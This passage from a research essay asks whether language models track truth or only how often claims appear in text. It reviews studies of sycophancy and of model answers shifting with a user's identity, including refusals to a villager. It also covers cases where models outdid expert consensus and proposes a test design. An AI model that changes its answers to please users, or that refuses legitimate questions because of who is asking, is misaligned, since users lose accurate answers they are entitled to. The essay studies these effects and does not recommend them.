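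The conversations Kearney and colleagues used differ in content as well as style. In some, people had been invited to discuss their values or a controversial topic, so a model may have responded to a user's opinions instead of to hints about age or gender. The study is good evidence that ordinary context shifts answers, but it doesn't separate sycophancy from the other explanations.

*Native Design Bias* (Reusens, Borchert and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect of wording more successfully. In the study, 124 people wrote over 12,000 prompts for the same set of tasks. On tasks with an objectively correct answer, GPT-4o was right 94% of the time for native English speakers and 93% of the time for non-native speakers, and the gaps in the four other models were no larger. The writers had at least a high school level of English, so these results do not cover English as broken as Alexei's.

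Reusens and colleagues then told each model whether the writer was a native speaker and asked it to respond accordingly. All five models now did significantly better for native speakers. When the researchers swapped the labels, only two models still did significantly better for the actual native speakers, and Claude 3 Sonnet reacted most strongly to the label. A description of the user can matter apart from the user's wording, although asking a model to respond "accordingly" practically tells it to adapt.

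Distraction is harder to isolate, because almost any sentence about a user gives the model some information about them. When Zhang and colleagues tested a few phrases from real conversations, "I was born in 1985" changed Llama 3.3's accuracy by 2.1 points, while "As a father" and "I am interning at a company" each changed it by less than one point. A birth year is almost no evidence of whether someone understands science, so when a biography shifts accuracy by a point or two, the person it describes may not be the reason.

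### Removing the effect

Zhang and colleagues remove the user's identity from the prompt, since it is irrelevant to most factual questions. Their method finds descriptions of the user, asks a language model whether each one affects the correct answer, and deletes those that do not. The main model then answers the cleaned question, and an optional last step adapts the style to the user without changing the content. Across three models and four tests, this reduced the differences between identities by 77% on average. Accuracy on TruthfulQA was 80.5%, almost the same as the 80.3% for questions without an identity.

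A system instruction to ignore the user's identity worked less well. It reduced the differences on TruthfulQA by 11% and increased them by 32% on a test of harmful requests.

Successfully removing the cue does not help distinguish the four explanations, because they all predict that the effect will disappear with the biography. The method also handles only identities that a user states outright. It would delete "I am a high school student" but leave broken English and a story about fishing largely unchanged.

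Sun and colleagues instead intervene in the model's internal states. They compute how a user's history changes the state at one layer, and train a probe to estimate the probability that the history is interfering with a factual answer. If the probability is high, they subtract the change, which restores the state the model would have had without the history. A milder version pushes the state towards the average for factual answers. These methods raised a combined score for factual and personal questions by more than 50% on average.

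Bensal and colleagues trace much of the sycophancy in memory systems to notes that record what the user said but leave out the assistant's correction. Including the assistant's replies in the notes, or storing a summary of the whole conversation, reduced sycophancy. *PersistBench* (2026) reports that switching memory off also reduces it substantially, though this loses the benefits of memory.

Making a model less responsive to users has a similar drawback. In one comparison by Shapira and colleagues, where half of the suggested answers were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. But when the suggestion came from a reliable source, Opus 5 still accepted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. When the researchers set 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy to zero in two smaller models, the models also became less willing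 to accept valid corrections. Developers would need a way to make a model discount unsupported claims without also ignoring good evidence.

### Which explanations survive

Distraction probably explains part of the drop in accuracy for Llama 3, which also did worse after some biographies of educated users. It probably also explains many shifts of a point or two. But it cannot explain why Claude scored very differently with the two matched Iranian biographies.

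The idea that Claude was adopting a voice fits its wrong answers better. Some of its replies were plainly in character, and experiments on Gemma show that giving the model a role can change both its answers and its truth readings. For Claude, this is still a conjecture because outside researchers can't access its internal states.

Sycophancy in the usual sense doesn't explain the refusals. A model that declines to tell a Russian villager about bombs is adapting to the user, but it is hardly telling him what he wants to hear. Post-training that teaches a model to be careful about who receives sensitive information could produce such refusals without changing the model's representation of the answer.

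The model's weights are the same for every user, and Claude answered the questions correctly for nearly everyone else, so something in those weights supports the right answer across a wide range of contexts. Zhang and colleagues' probes suggest that it often remains active when the answer changes, though there may be exceptions. The view that a model holds no fact apart from context is therefore true only in the weak sense that every output depends on the whole input, not in the stronger sense that nothing about the Coriolis effect stays the same when the user changes.

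A truth direction that changes with context would not prove that a model lacks a representation of fact. A person reading a novel keeps track of what is true in the story. A probe that detected this would give different results when the person switched to a newspaper, even though the person knew all along which events really happened.

The effect of context on a model's answers does not by itself show whether the model represents truth or only what is commonly written. A program could store a table of correct answers and follow a rule to give a wrong one to anybody who mentions fishing. Mentioning fishing would then change every answer, although the program would still store the correct ones. A second program could count the answers in its training text and always give the most frequent one, regardless of the user. Context would never change its answers, but it would have no way to distinguish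 truth from popularity. To tell the two programs apart, one would have to ask both a question whose most frequent answer is false.

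## Can a model be right where the text is wrong or silent?

Computer scientists have long asked how quickly the work of multiplying two matrices, which are square tables of numbers with n rows and n columns, must grow as n increases. For decades, the most common answer was wrong. The ordinary method takes about n³ multiplications. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) recounts that Volker Strassen found a method in 1969 that takes about n^2.81 operations, and that others had lowered the exponent to about 2.371 by 2024. The exponent can't go below 2, because the result has n² entries, and many researchers expected 2 to be the true value. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) presented "exponent two" as the field's goal, and IFLScience reported that most experts thought it achievable.

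On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is exactly 2.25. For tables with 10,000 rows, an exponent of 2.25 instead of 2 means about ten times as much work, ignoring constant factors.

In October, OpenAI published a proof that an exponent of 9/4 is achievable. Several researchers re-proved this in their own ways, and Shpilka (2026) explained it for specialists in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. The November paper proves that no method can do better. According to Maier, the proof assumes that a better method exists and shows that one could use it to repeatedly reduce the resources needed by a certain kind of network, which tests whether all the words in a list are different. A separate proof sets a minimum for those resources, so the assumption leads to a contradiction.

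OpenAI also wrote the result in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that an independent rebuild of that proof passed two different checking programs.

Careful writers had always called 2 a conjecture, so the text was wrong about what to expect, not about an established fact. Still, a model that only followed expert opinion would have kept looking for ways to reach 2. The model that found the proof could draw on published mathematics, such as Strassen's theory and sorting networks. But true statements have consequences that nobody has written down, and a system that can work these out is not limited to the answers in its training text.

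### A story about a joke

Many websites and programs use digital signatures based on elliptic curves to prove they are genuine. The US standards agency NIST adopted a set of these curves in 2000. Each comes from a seed, a number that the National Security Agency supplied without explaining its origin. Some people suspected that the seeds hid a weakness.

The best-known story was that Jerry Solinas, an employee of the agency, had made the seeds from a humorous sentence. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes a recollection that the sentence was something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Schneier's *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* repeated the rumour when announcing a prize of about $12,000 for the answer, and called the search a password-cracking challenge. Anyone who believed the story would have searched by trying English sentences.

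*Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning this theory. In under 30 minutes, Claude found that the seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator that someone had started from the computer's clock.

Valsorda (2026, *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*) wrote a separate program to confirm this. For example, the seed of the P-256 curve is the 1,842nd seed the generator produces if it starts from the time 01:52:34 on August 16, 1997.

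A coincidence is practically impossible. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds, so even with 10,000 seeds for each starting time, there are only about 6 × 10¹¹ candidates. A 20-byte seed has 2¹⁶⁰ possible values, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸, so the probability that any of them matches a given seed by chance is about 4 × 10⁻³⁷. Valsorda could not explain why the standard left out roughly half of the valid seeds from these starting times, but that doesn't affect the match.

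Claude had probably seen the story about the joke in training, since the prize had been public for three years. But its training text would also have included a lot of code, and programmers very often start random number generators from the clock. General text about programming therefore pointed towards the right answer, even though the text about these particular seeds supported the wrong one. Claude's success shows that a model can set aside the most common explanation of a particular event, but not that Claude did so without help from other common text. Leaving the story out of the prompt, as the employee did, may also have helped, because models readily adopt claims in their context.

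### Calculations that nobody had published

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked physicists for research calculations with definite but unpublished answers, then tested models on them. Contributors often took a problem from one of their recent papers and changed its conditions so that the old answer no longer applied. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less. The models worked without human hints. They could always write and run programs, and in one of two test setups they could also search the web.

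| Model | Correct out of 50, with web search | Correct out of 50, without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Some of the mistakes are what one would expect from a system that reproduces text. One problem concerned a black hole in four-dimensional spacetime, but the relevant paper covers five dimensions. Gemini and GLM used the paper's formulas without adapting them. Opus once took starting values from a related paper even though the question gave different ones. Astra avoided these errors, which suggests that the stronger model was better at detecting when a published answer did not apply.

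The models' knowledge of the methods came from text, though their final numbers did not. Chandra and colleagues conclude from the small difference between the two conditions that leading models have memorised much of the physics literature.

*Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes Suvrat Raju, one of the physicists behind the test, as saying that Astra's score was originally in the "late eighties". When the researchers checked the apparent mistakes, the models kept responding that the experts' answers were wrong. The experts rechecked their calculations, found subtle errors, and corrected them. In each of these cases, the corrected answer agreed with Astra's. Each problem is worth two percentage points, so the rise to 98% implies that the experts re-marked about five of Astra's answers as right.

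A model that had only learned to match experts could hardly have done this. However, the researchers looked for errors only where Astra disagreed with an expert, so they would have missed any mistake that both had made. Some contributors had used AI to help solve their problems, and Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that this leaked answers. The experts' errors were also private, so Astra did not have to overcome a false answer repeated many times in its training text, as it would with a popular misconception.

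### Averaging out errors

A model can outperform the people it learned from even if it has nothing to go on except their answers. Suppose that 40% of players find the best move in a chess position and the other 60% divide equally among six bad moves. A model that matches these frequencies finds the best move 40% of the time. But a program that uses a model can also make it favour its more probable answers. It does this with a setting called the temperature, T, which changes the probability p of each answer to

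p^(1/T) / Σ p^(1/T),

where the sum runs over all the answers. At T = 1 nothing changes, and as T approaches 0, the model always gives its most probable answer.

| How the other 60% answer | Correct at T = 1 | Correct at T = 0.5 | Correct as T approaches 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six different errors, 10% each | 40% | 73% | 100% |
| All make the same error | 40% | 31% | 0% |

In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues found this effect in real chess games. They trained a model on games by players rated no higher than 1,000, and at a low sampling temperature it played at about 1,500. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them, apparently because their games were less varied.

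This is still a form of consensus. The model takes a vote among the people who wrote its training text, and the vote is right only if their mistakes differ. If most of them make the same mistake, such as believing that knuckle cracking causes arthritis, a low temperature makes the model's answers worse.

Averaging people's answers cannot explain the three results from autumn 2026. Computer scientists would have voted for an exponent of 2, and people who had written about the seeds would probably have voted for the joke. The physics problems had no published answers to average.

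### Learning from checked answers

Training on automatically checked answers gives a model a signal that doesn't depend on how often people write an answer. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and a program checks each one against a known answer or by running a test. The training algorithm then makes successful attempts more likely and unsuccessful ones less likely.

A simplified calculation shows how this differs from pretraining. Suppose that a model gives the right answer to a problem with probability 0.1, one common wrong answer with probability 0.6, and various others with a total probability of 0.3. The reward r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the average reward is 0.1. In a basic form of this training, the score that determines an answer's probability changes in proportion to

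p × (r − average reward).

This is 0.1 × 0.9, or +0.09, for the right answer. It is 0.6 × (−0.1), or −0.06, for the common wrong answer, and −0.03 for the other wrong answers combined, so the most common wrong answer is reduced the most. If training continues, the probability of the right answer approaches 1. Pretraining on text with the same frequencies would have left it at 0.1.

Frequency still matters at the start, because training can reward a right answer only if the model sometimes produces one. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds is about 0.16%. Developers therefore rely on pretraining and easier problems to get the model to succeed often enough to learn.

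The training strengthens the steps that led to correct answers on the practice problems, such as trying a special case or rechecking a calculation, and these steps can help with problems that have no answer key. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists reinforcement learning among the methods used to develop that model. None of the three cases compares the same model trained with and without checked answers, so we can't tell from them how much this training contributed to the success.

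Tools give a model more information while it works. The equations in the black hole problem have no exact written solution, so the model has to write a program that solves them numerically. The program's result depends on the equations, not on whether anyone has written it before. Web search departs less from consensus, because it brings in more text. It can supply a specialised paper in place of a formula the model only partly recalls, but it can also return a popular error. In the physics test, Astra solved three more problems with search, Opus solved the same number, and GLM solved five fewer. Chandra and colleagues ran each model only once per condition, so these differences could be due to chance. All the models could run programs in both conditions, so the test doesn't measure how much running programs helped.

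### Whether the checker supplies the truth

A sceptic could accept all these results and still argue that the model produces plausible text and an external checker picks out the true parts. Lean checks whether a proof is valid, the published seeds show whether a guess about their origin is right, and an answer key determines which attempts training will reward.

The reply is partly right. Mácha's truth source problem was that nobody gives a model statements reliably marked as true. A checker does provide such statements, but they come from outside the training text, so the sceptic can still hold that text alone doesn't provide them.

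But a checker can only accept or reject what it receives. If a proof has 100 steps and ten possibilities at each, a blind search has 10¹⁰⁰ sequences to try, which is infeasible even with a perfect checker. The model has to make valid steps far more probable than chance would. The seeds are a smaller example. Anyone could have tested a guess against the published seeds, but nobody had made the right guess before someone suspected that the generator started from the clock. After that, a computer could quickly try every second in two years.

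The physics test is harder for the sceptic to explain. The models could check their own work by running programs, but they never saw the answer key. In several cases the key was wrong and Astra was right, so those correct answers cannot have come from the key. Training with checkers may have made Astra good at physics, as marked exercises do for a student, but Astra had to answer the test questions without that help.

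These arguments show that a model can answer correctly without relying on how often the answer appears in text, but not that it has a general representation of truth. A pocket calculator multiplies 1,241 by 123 correctly, and nobody thinks it has a concept of fact. A model might likewise have reliable methods for mathematics and physics without an internal marker of truth that also applies to history or medicine.

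The results also count somewhat against the persona view. No reliable speaker had stated the answers, so the model could not have learned them from one. Imitating an excellent physicist could explain why the model tried to be correct, but it still had to do the calculation to write what the physicist would write next.

### Text from before a discovery

For a more direct test, one could train a model only on text up to a certain year, such as 1980, and ask it what causes stomach ulcers. Until the 1980s, medical writers mostly blamed stress and excess acid, but we now know that a bacterium causes many ulcers. If the model only followed the text, it should answer stress and acid.

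That answer would not prove much, though, because a careful doctor with the same books might have given it too. The fairest questions are about later discoveries for which the older text already contains the evidence. For example, astronomers had published a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit decades before Einstein explained it with general relativity in 1915. Text up to 1911 contains the discrepancy and much of the relevant mathematics but not the explanation, so a model trained on that text could not produce the explanation by copying it.

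Such an experiment has practical difficulties. Old books often survive in later editions with modern introductions, and even a few misdated pages could reveal the answer. Much less text survives from before 1911 than exists today, so a model trained on it would probably be weaker and might fail for that reason alone. Researchers also know which discovery they are hoping for and may hint at it in their questions. Post-training could also introduce modern knowledge if modern people or models write the example answers.

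Results on questions that are still open avoid most of these problems, because the cut-off date is the present. No text written before autumn 2026 could have contained a proof that the exponent is 9/4. However, nobody can choose such questions in advance to represent different kinds of popular error, and so far most come from subjects where a computer can check the answer.

### Where no program can check

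Most facts that people ask about do not belong to those subjects.

| Question | What could check an answer | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Is this proof valid? | A proof checker | Someone has to state the problem formally |
| Does this program work? | Running it on test cases | The tests may miss an error |
| Does cracking your knuckles cause arthritis? | Studies that follow people for many years | Slow, and people differ in other ways |
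| Why did a medieval king change his mind? | Surviving documents | The evidence is itself text, and may be biased |
| Did a new law reduce crime? | Comparisons between places or periods | Researchers disagree about causes |

Developers can still build answer keys for medicine and history, but they have to take the answers from experts or reference works. Rewarding a model for matching such a key teaches it to agree with documented opinion. That is better than teaching it to repeat popular misconceptions, since a medical key would reward the correct answer about whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. But where the experts are wrong, the same training would reward their error and penalise the correct answer.

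Even in mathematics, answers are less reliable without an automatic check. Maier notes that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts in October after a sign error was found, and none had a computer-checked proof. In medicine or history, a similar error might go unnoticed for years because no calculation would expose it.

Better reasoning could help in these subjects too, for instance if a model notices that a hundred articles all rely on the same source. But longer reasoning did not reliably correct the false claims that Slocum and colleagues had trained into their models.

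## How to test whether a model separates truth from frequency

To distinguish a model that represents truth from one that only follows common text, a test must vary whether an answer is true independently of whether it is the more frequent answer in the training text.

| | More frequent answer | Less frequent answer |
|---|---|---|
| True | Paris is in France | Cracking your knuckles does not cause arthritis |
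| False | Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis | Paris is in Japan |

A model that represents truth and a model that represents only what is commonly written should both say that Paris is in France and not in Japan. They should disagree only about truths that are rarely written and falsehoods that are often written, such as the wrong answers about knuckles, which make up 600 of the 1,000 answers in the invented collection used earlier. Ordinary trivia contains few of either, so a score of 95% on a trivia test is weak evidence for any view of what a model represents.

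*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* nearly fills these two cells. Its tests include 287 surprising truths, such as that silver conducts electricity better than copper, and 277 misconceptions, such as that frogs are reptiles. But the researchers sorted the claims by how true they sound rather than by how often they occur. Surprising facts make good trivia, so the claim that a day on Mercury is longer than its year may appear often in the training text, and its denial hardly ever. That would make it a common truth, but only counting how often each appears can settle this.

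### Counting answers in the training text

The Olmo models are well suited to this test because their developers publish the training text and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that counts how often any phrase occurs in such a collection of text. The tool uses a sorted list with one entry for each position in the text, running from that position to the end. For the word "banana", the list is *a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana*. The two entries that begin with "an" are next to each other, so the program can count them by finding the first and the last. In a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens, a count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. A public website provides counts for four collections, including Dolma, which has about three trillion tokens.

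The count for a phrase depends on how it is spelled. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) describes adding up separate counts for capital and lowercase first letters and for straight and curly apostrophes. It also gives the size of each collection, which readers need to compare counts between collections. For example, 1,000 occurrences are 2.6 per billion tokens in the Pile, an older collection, but 0.4 per billion in Dolma.

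The collection should also be the one the model was trained on. The same paper uses Dolma as a stand-in for OLMo 2's training text and warns that its rates are therefore approximate. Liu and colleagues provide software for indexing other collections. The index takes 7 bytes per token, so Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion training tokens would need at least 41 terabytes of storage. If the developers repeated a document in training, each repetition should be counted.

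A bigger difficulty is that people can make one claim in hundreds of ways. *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes that it is hard to estimate how prevalent a fact is even with full access to the data. One solution is to search for documents that contain both "knuckle" and "arthritis", then have people read a random sample. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 4,000 documents match, and that in a sample of 400, 200 say knuckle cracking causes arthritis, 140 say it doesn't, and 60 do neither. We would then estimate that 2,000 of the 4,000 documents make the false claim and 1,400 deny it, or 0.7 true answers for every false one.

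### Balancing the questions

Ravfogel and colleagues point out that truth in natural text is correlated with style, topic and frequency. If all the popular falsehoods in a test came from folklore and all the rare truths from chemistry, a model could separate them by topic. The test should therefore include popular falsehoods and rare truths from every topic, with true and false answers of similar length and style.

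Corrections of myths often contain "not", so a model that tends to answer "no" would seem to know the truth. The researcher can ask both whether knuckle cracking causes arthritis and whether it is harmless to the joints, so that "yes" is right half the time. Models also often favour one position in multiple-choice questions, so the researcher should present each pair of answers in both orders, as Schuster and colleagues did with their contradictory tables.

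### A worked example

Suppose that a researcher has 500 questions, each with one true answer and one false rival, in five groups according to how often the training text gives each answer. All numbers in this example are invented. For each question, the researcher compares the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers and fits the equation

ln(P(true) / P(false)) = τ + φ ln(n(true) / n(false)),

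where n is the number of times the training text gives an answer. The coefficient φ measures how strongly the model responds to frequency. The coefficient τ measures how much it favours the true answer when both are equally frequent. Under pure frequency matching, the probabilities have the same ratio as the counts, so τ is 0 and φ is 1.

| Model | τ | φ | 9 true to 1 false | 3 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 9 |
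|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure frequency matching | 0 | 1 | 90% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| Exaggerated frequency | 0 | 2 | 99% | 90% | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| Pure truth tracking | 3 | 0 | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Mixture | 1 | 0.5 | 89% | 82% | 73% | 61% | 48% |

Each percentage is the probability of the true answer. When the truth is nine times as common as the error, the mixture looks almost the same as frequency matching, and a model that exaggerates frequencies does better than the one that tracks truth. The differences become clear only when the error is at least as common as the truth.

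For example, the mixture's log odds are 1.55 at 3 to 1 and 0.45 at 1 to 3. Their average, 1.0, is τ. Dividing their difference, 1.1, by the difference between ln 3 and ln(1/3), which is 2.2, gives a φ of 0.5. This model would give an error better odds than the truth once the error was more than e^(τ/φ), or about 7.4, times as common. Results from real questions would scatter around the line, so the researcher would estimate both coefficients by regression, with a separate baseline for each topic.

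The equation can be applied to one published experiment. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov also measured the correct solution's share of the probability with different numbers of random errors:

| Random errors per correct solution | Share under frequency matching | Measured share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% |

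Treating these average shares as probabilities gives a best fit of about 0.24 for τ and 0.59 for φ. The small model slightly favored correct solutions and responded less than proportionally to frequency. A model that had learned the frequencies imperfectly would also have a low φ, so the low φ is not evidence of truth tracking. For most of the coherent errors, τ was about zero.

For real facts, φ is clearly positive. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that how often a fact appears in the training text strongly predicts whether a model recalls it, from early in training onwards. The analysis doesn't include popular false alternatives to those facts, so it can't be used to estimate τ.

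A model could also have a positive τ because it matches the frequencies in one type of source. In the invented knuckle collection, medical pages give the true answer nine times as often as the false one, although the whole collection favours the error by 600 to 400. If a model treated the question as medical text and matched the frequencies there, a researcher using the overall counts would calculate a τ of 2.6. The researcher should therefore count answers separately in reference works, forums and news, and include in the test some errors that reference works also repeat. If τ disappears when calculated from the counts for the relevant type of source, the model was matching the frequencies in that type.

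τ should also be measured at several checkpoints, because its value could change sharply from one to the next. In a related test from *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, the answers to the worked examples in the prompt were 1, 2, 3 and so on, so a model could either continue the sequence or solve the next sum. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 solved 81% of the sums after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, none after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

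### Asking what people say and what is true

The first extension is to ask the model whether each claim is true and whether most people would say it is. For a popular falsehood, the right answers are "no" and "yes". The instructions should explain the difference, since models asked about a user's belief often judge whether the belief is true instead. A model that separates truth from popularity should have a high τ on the first question and a τ near zero on the second.

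*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) asked 35 models and 2,046 people whether they agreed with a statement and whether they thought most other people would, using 4,407 statements in total. The models' two answers differed only about 10% of the time, mostly on sayings. Claude 3 Opus, for example, disagreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up" but correctly predicted that most people would agree. This shows that at least some models can report a common opinion without adopting it. But a saying like this isn't clearly true or false, so the study can't show whether a model's own answer is correct when most people are wrong.

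Psychological myths are better for that purpose. Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, gave four models 50 statements that earlier researchers had put to people, such as the claim that handwriting reveals personality. The models accepted between 8% and 24% of the myths, compared with 51% and 63% in two sets of human results. The models could also write persuasive passages on either side. After reading a passage in favour of each myth, Llama 3.3 accepted 65% of the myths and Llama 4 accepted 4%. Most of these models evidently had both the myth and its correction available, and the context affected which one they gave. Koopman and Zuccon did not ask the models what most people believe, but the human results would make answers to that question easy to mark.

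The gap between the two answers may also help identify the true one. In surveys, an answer that is more common than people expected is often right, because informed people know both the truth and the popular error. *On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) applies this idea to a single model's probabilities. Choosing "surprisingly likely" answers raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by up to 24 percentage points, though not in every category. Judging these models by raw probability alone therefore understates how much they can help find the true answer.

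The source a model calls more reliable can also differ from the one it relies on. Schuster and colleagues asked models which of two sources was more credible and compared the replies with the source whose facts the models used. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the models named one source as more credible but favored facts from the other. A test that asks a model what is true should therefore include a task that depends on the fact, such as advising a patient who wants to protect their joints.

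### Inserting invented facts

The second extension uses invented facts, so the researcher doesn't have to count how often a claim appears in real text. The researcher writes documents about invented people or places, decides how often each version of a fact appears, and trains a model on the documents. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) does this with biographies of 2,000 invented people, half of whom also have a second biography that contradicts the first. The researchers used GPT-2 and removed any name that occurred in its training text.

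Most such collections use isolated facts. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) explains that this is useful because no fact follows from another, so a correct answer must come from memory and not from reasoning. It is a drawback for studying truth, though, because if 80 documents say that an invented woman was born in Oslo and 20 say Lima, only the experimenter's decision makes either version true.

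Some independent evidence has to favour one version. Suppose that 80 documents say the invented town of Osta lies higher than the town of Velm, and 20 say the reverse. Other documents, which never mention height, describe a river that flows from Velm to Osta. Water runs downhill, so the minority is right. Half of the minority claims should come from a newspaper that has been right about other towns, and half from one that has been wrong. The researcher can then add a term to the equation:

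ln(P(true) / P(false)) = τ + φ ln(n(true) / n(false)) + λS,

where S is 1 if the reliable newspaper gives the true version and −1 if it gives the false one. In the second case the unreliable newspaper is the one that happens to be right. A positive λ with τ at zero would mean that the model follows trusted sources and ignores the river.

Li and colleagues found that models could learn which sources to prefer from a sign as subtle as whether a made-up journal's volume number was above or below 1,000. The preference kept growing until about the tenth pass through the data, so a short training run might miss it. When the source's name came at the end of a text, the model's internal states did not separate the two groups of sources. Order also mattered in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tests with aliases, where the reliability mark affected learning only if the person's real name came last. A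 document should therefore name its source before it states the fact.

The wording of the documents also matters. Zhang (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, found that models trained on a few plain statements tend to learn which words occur together, which is enough for simple questions but not for reasoning. Text that only implied the facts worked better. *The Future of Facts* suggests three suitable questions: what the fact is, whether the right answer is correct, and whether a wrong answer is correct. For the invented towns, a fourth question could ask which way to pump water.

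### Repeating the questions after a biography

In the third extension, each question appears after one of several dozen biographies, after a neutral text of the same length, and on its own. Poole-Dayan and colleagues did not include a neutral text. An even stricter control uses the same biography but adds a sentence stating that it describes someone other than the person asking, which changes who the biography is about while keeping its dialect and details.

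Here are invented results for 1,000 questions:

| Text before the question | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 45 | 5 |
| Neutral text | 925 | 70 | 5 |
| Biography, highly educated | 925 | 70 | 5 |
| Biography, little schooling | 800 | 120 | 80 |

Compared with no text, the last biography reduces the number of correct answers by 150. The neutral text reduces it by 25, so that part of the drop is distraction. The other 125 consist of 50 additional wrong answers and 75 additional refusals, which probably have different causes. A single accuracy figure would not separate these effects. Models also differ in how readily they decline. When Schuster and colleagues offered the option "Can't be answered" for contradictory tables without sources, Qwen2.5 32B gave it an average probability of 59.4%, and OLMo-2 32B gave it 0.2%.

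The researcher can also fit τ and φ separately for each kind of text, using questions from the truth-by-frequency design. Distraction should make answers more random and move both coefficients towards zero. If the model adopts the voice of someone with popular misconceptions, τ should fall while φ stays the same or rises, because most of the new errors will be common ones.

### What each view predicts

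The predictions are clearest for the simplest version of each view.

| Test | Only common text | Truth represented internally | Truth only through personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth crossed with frequency | τ near zero once the counts fit the context | τ above zero even where most reliable sources are wrong, if the model has other evidence | τ above zero only where reliable sources are right |
| "What is true?" and "What do most people say?" | Different answers only where the text discusses the error as an error | Different answers for little-discussed errors too | Answers of an expert and of an average person |
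| Invented facts | The more frequent version wins | The version that fits the river wins | The reliable newspaper's version wins, even if it is wrong |
| Biography | Answers and internal truth signal change together | Answers may change, but a signal for the fact remains | Answers and signal move towards the described person's beliefs |

The test with invented facts distinguishes the views most clearly because each view predicts a different outcome. In the biography test, the model's answers alone are not enough to distinguish the views, so that test is the least decisive.

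Real models will probably give mixed results. A test that distinguishes Joshi and colleagues' persona hypothesis from the hypothesis that models represent truth internally needs a case where otherwise reliable sources are wrong about something the model could infer from other evidence.

### Objections to the design

The most serious objection, which also applies to probes, is that the labels mostly come from expert opinion, so τ may measure agreement with experts rather than truth. For example, the list of psychological myths counts "Psychiatric labels stigmatize and cause harm to people" as false, but a model that disagrees is not obviously mistaken. Some labels can rest on a calculation instead. Mercury turns once every 58.65 Earth days and orbits the Sun every 87.97, so the time from one noon to the next is 1/(1/58.65 − 1/87.97), or about 176 days, which is two of its years. Other labels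 can come from discoveries, made after the training text ends, that showed the experts of the time were wrong. Neither is possible for most questions in medicine and history, so on those questions the test can separate expert opinion from popular opinion but not from truth.

A second objection is that people write at length about popular errors to correct them, which makes the truth frequent too. The knuckle count above partly addresses this by counting denials as true answers. Many famous myths then count as common truths and leave the informative cells, so myths that nobody corrects are more useful. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) compared people and language models on 28 statements about autism and found that the models were wrong more often (44.8% against 36.2%). The models did better than people on more technical or widely debunked myths, such as that screen use causes autism. This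 is the opposite of Koopman and Zuccon's overall result. The amount of debunking may explain the difference, but neither study counted corrections in the training text.

The companies behind the strongest models do not publish their training text. Researchers can still ask these models the paired questions and repeat the biography test, since neither requires counts, and use survey results as a rough measure of how popular an error is. Even open models learn from more than pretraining text. *Who Put the I in AI?* also searches OLMo 2's post-training data, but it searches preferred and rejected responses together, so a phrase found among them may be one the model learned to avoid. Open models are also less capable than the best closed ones. Since truth directions became more general in more capable models, a τ of zero for Olmo would not show whether a model like GPT-6.2 Astra separates truth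 from frequency.
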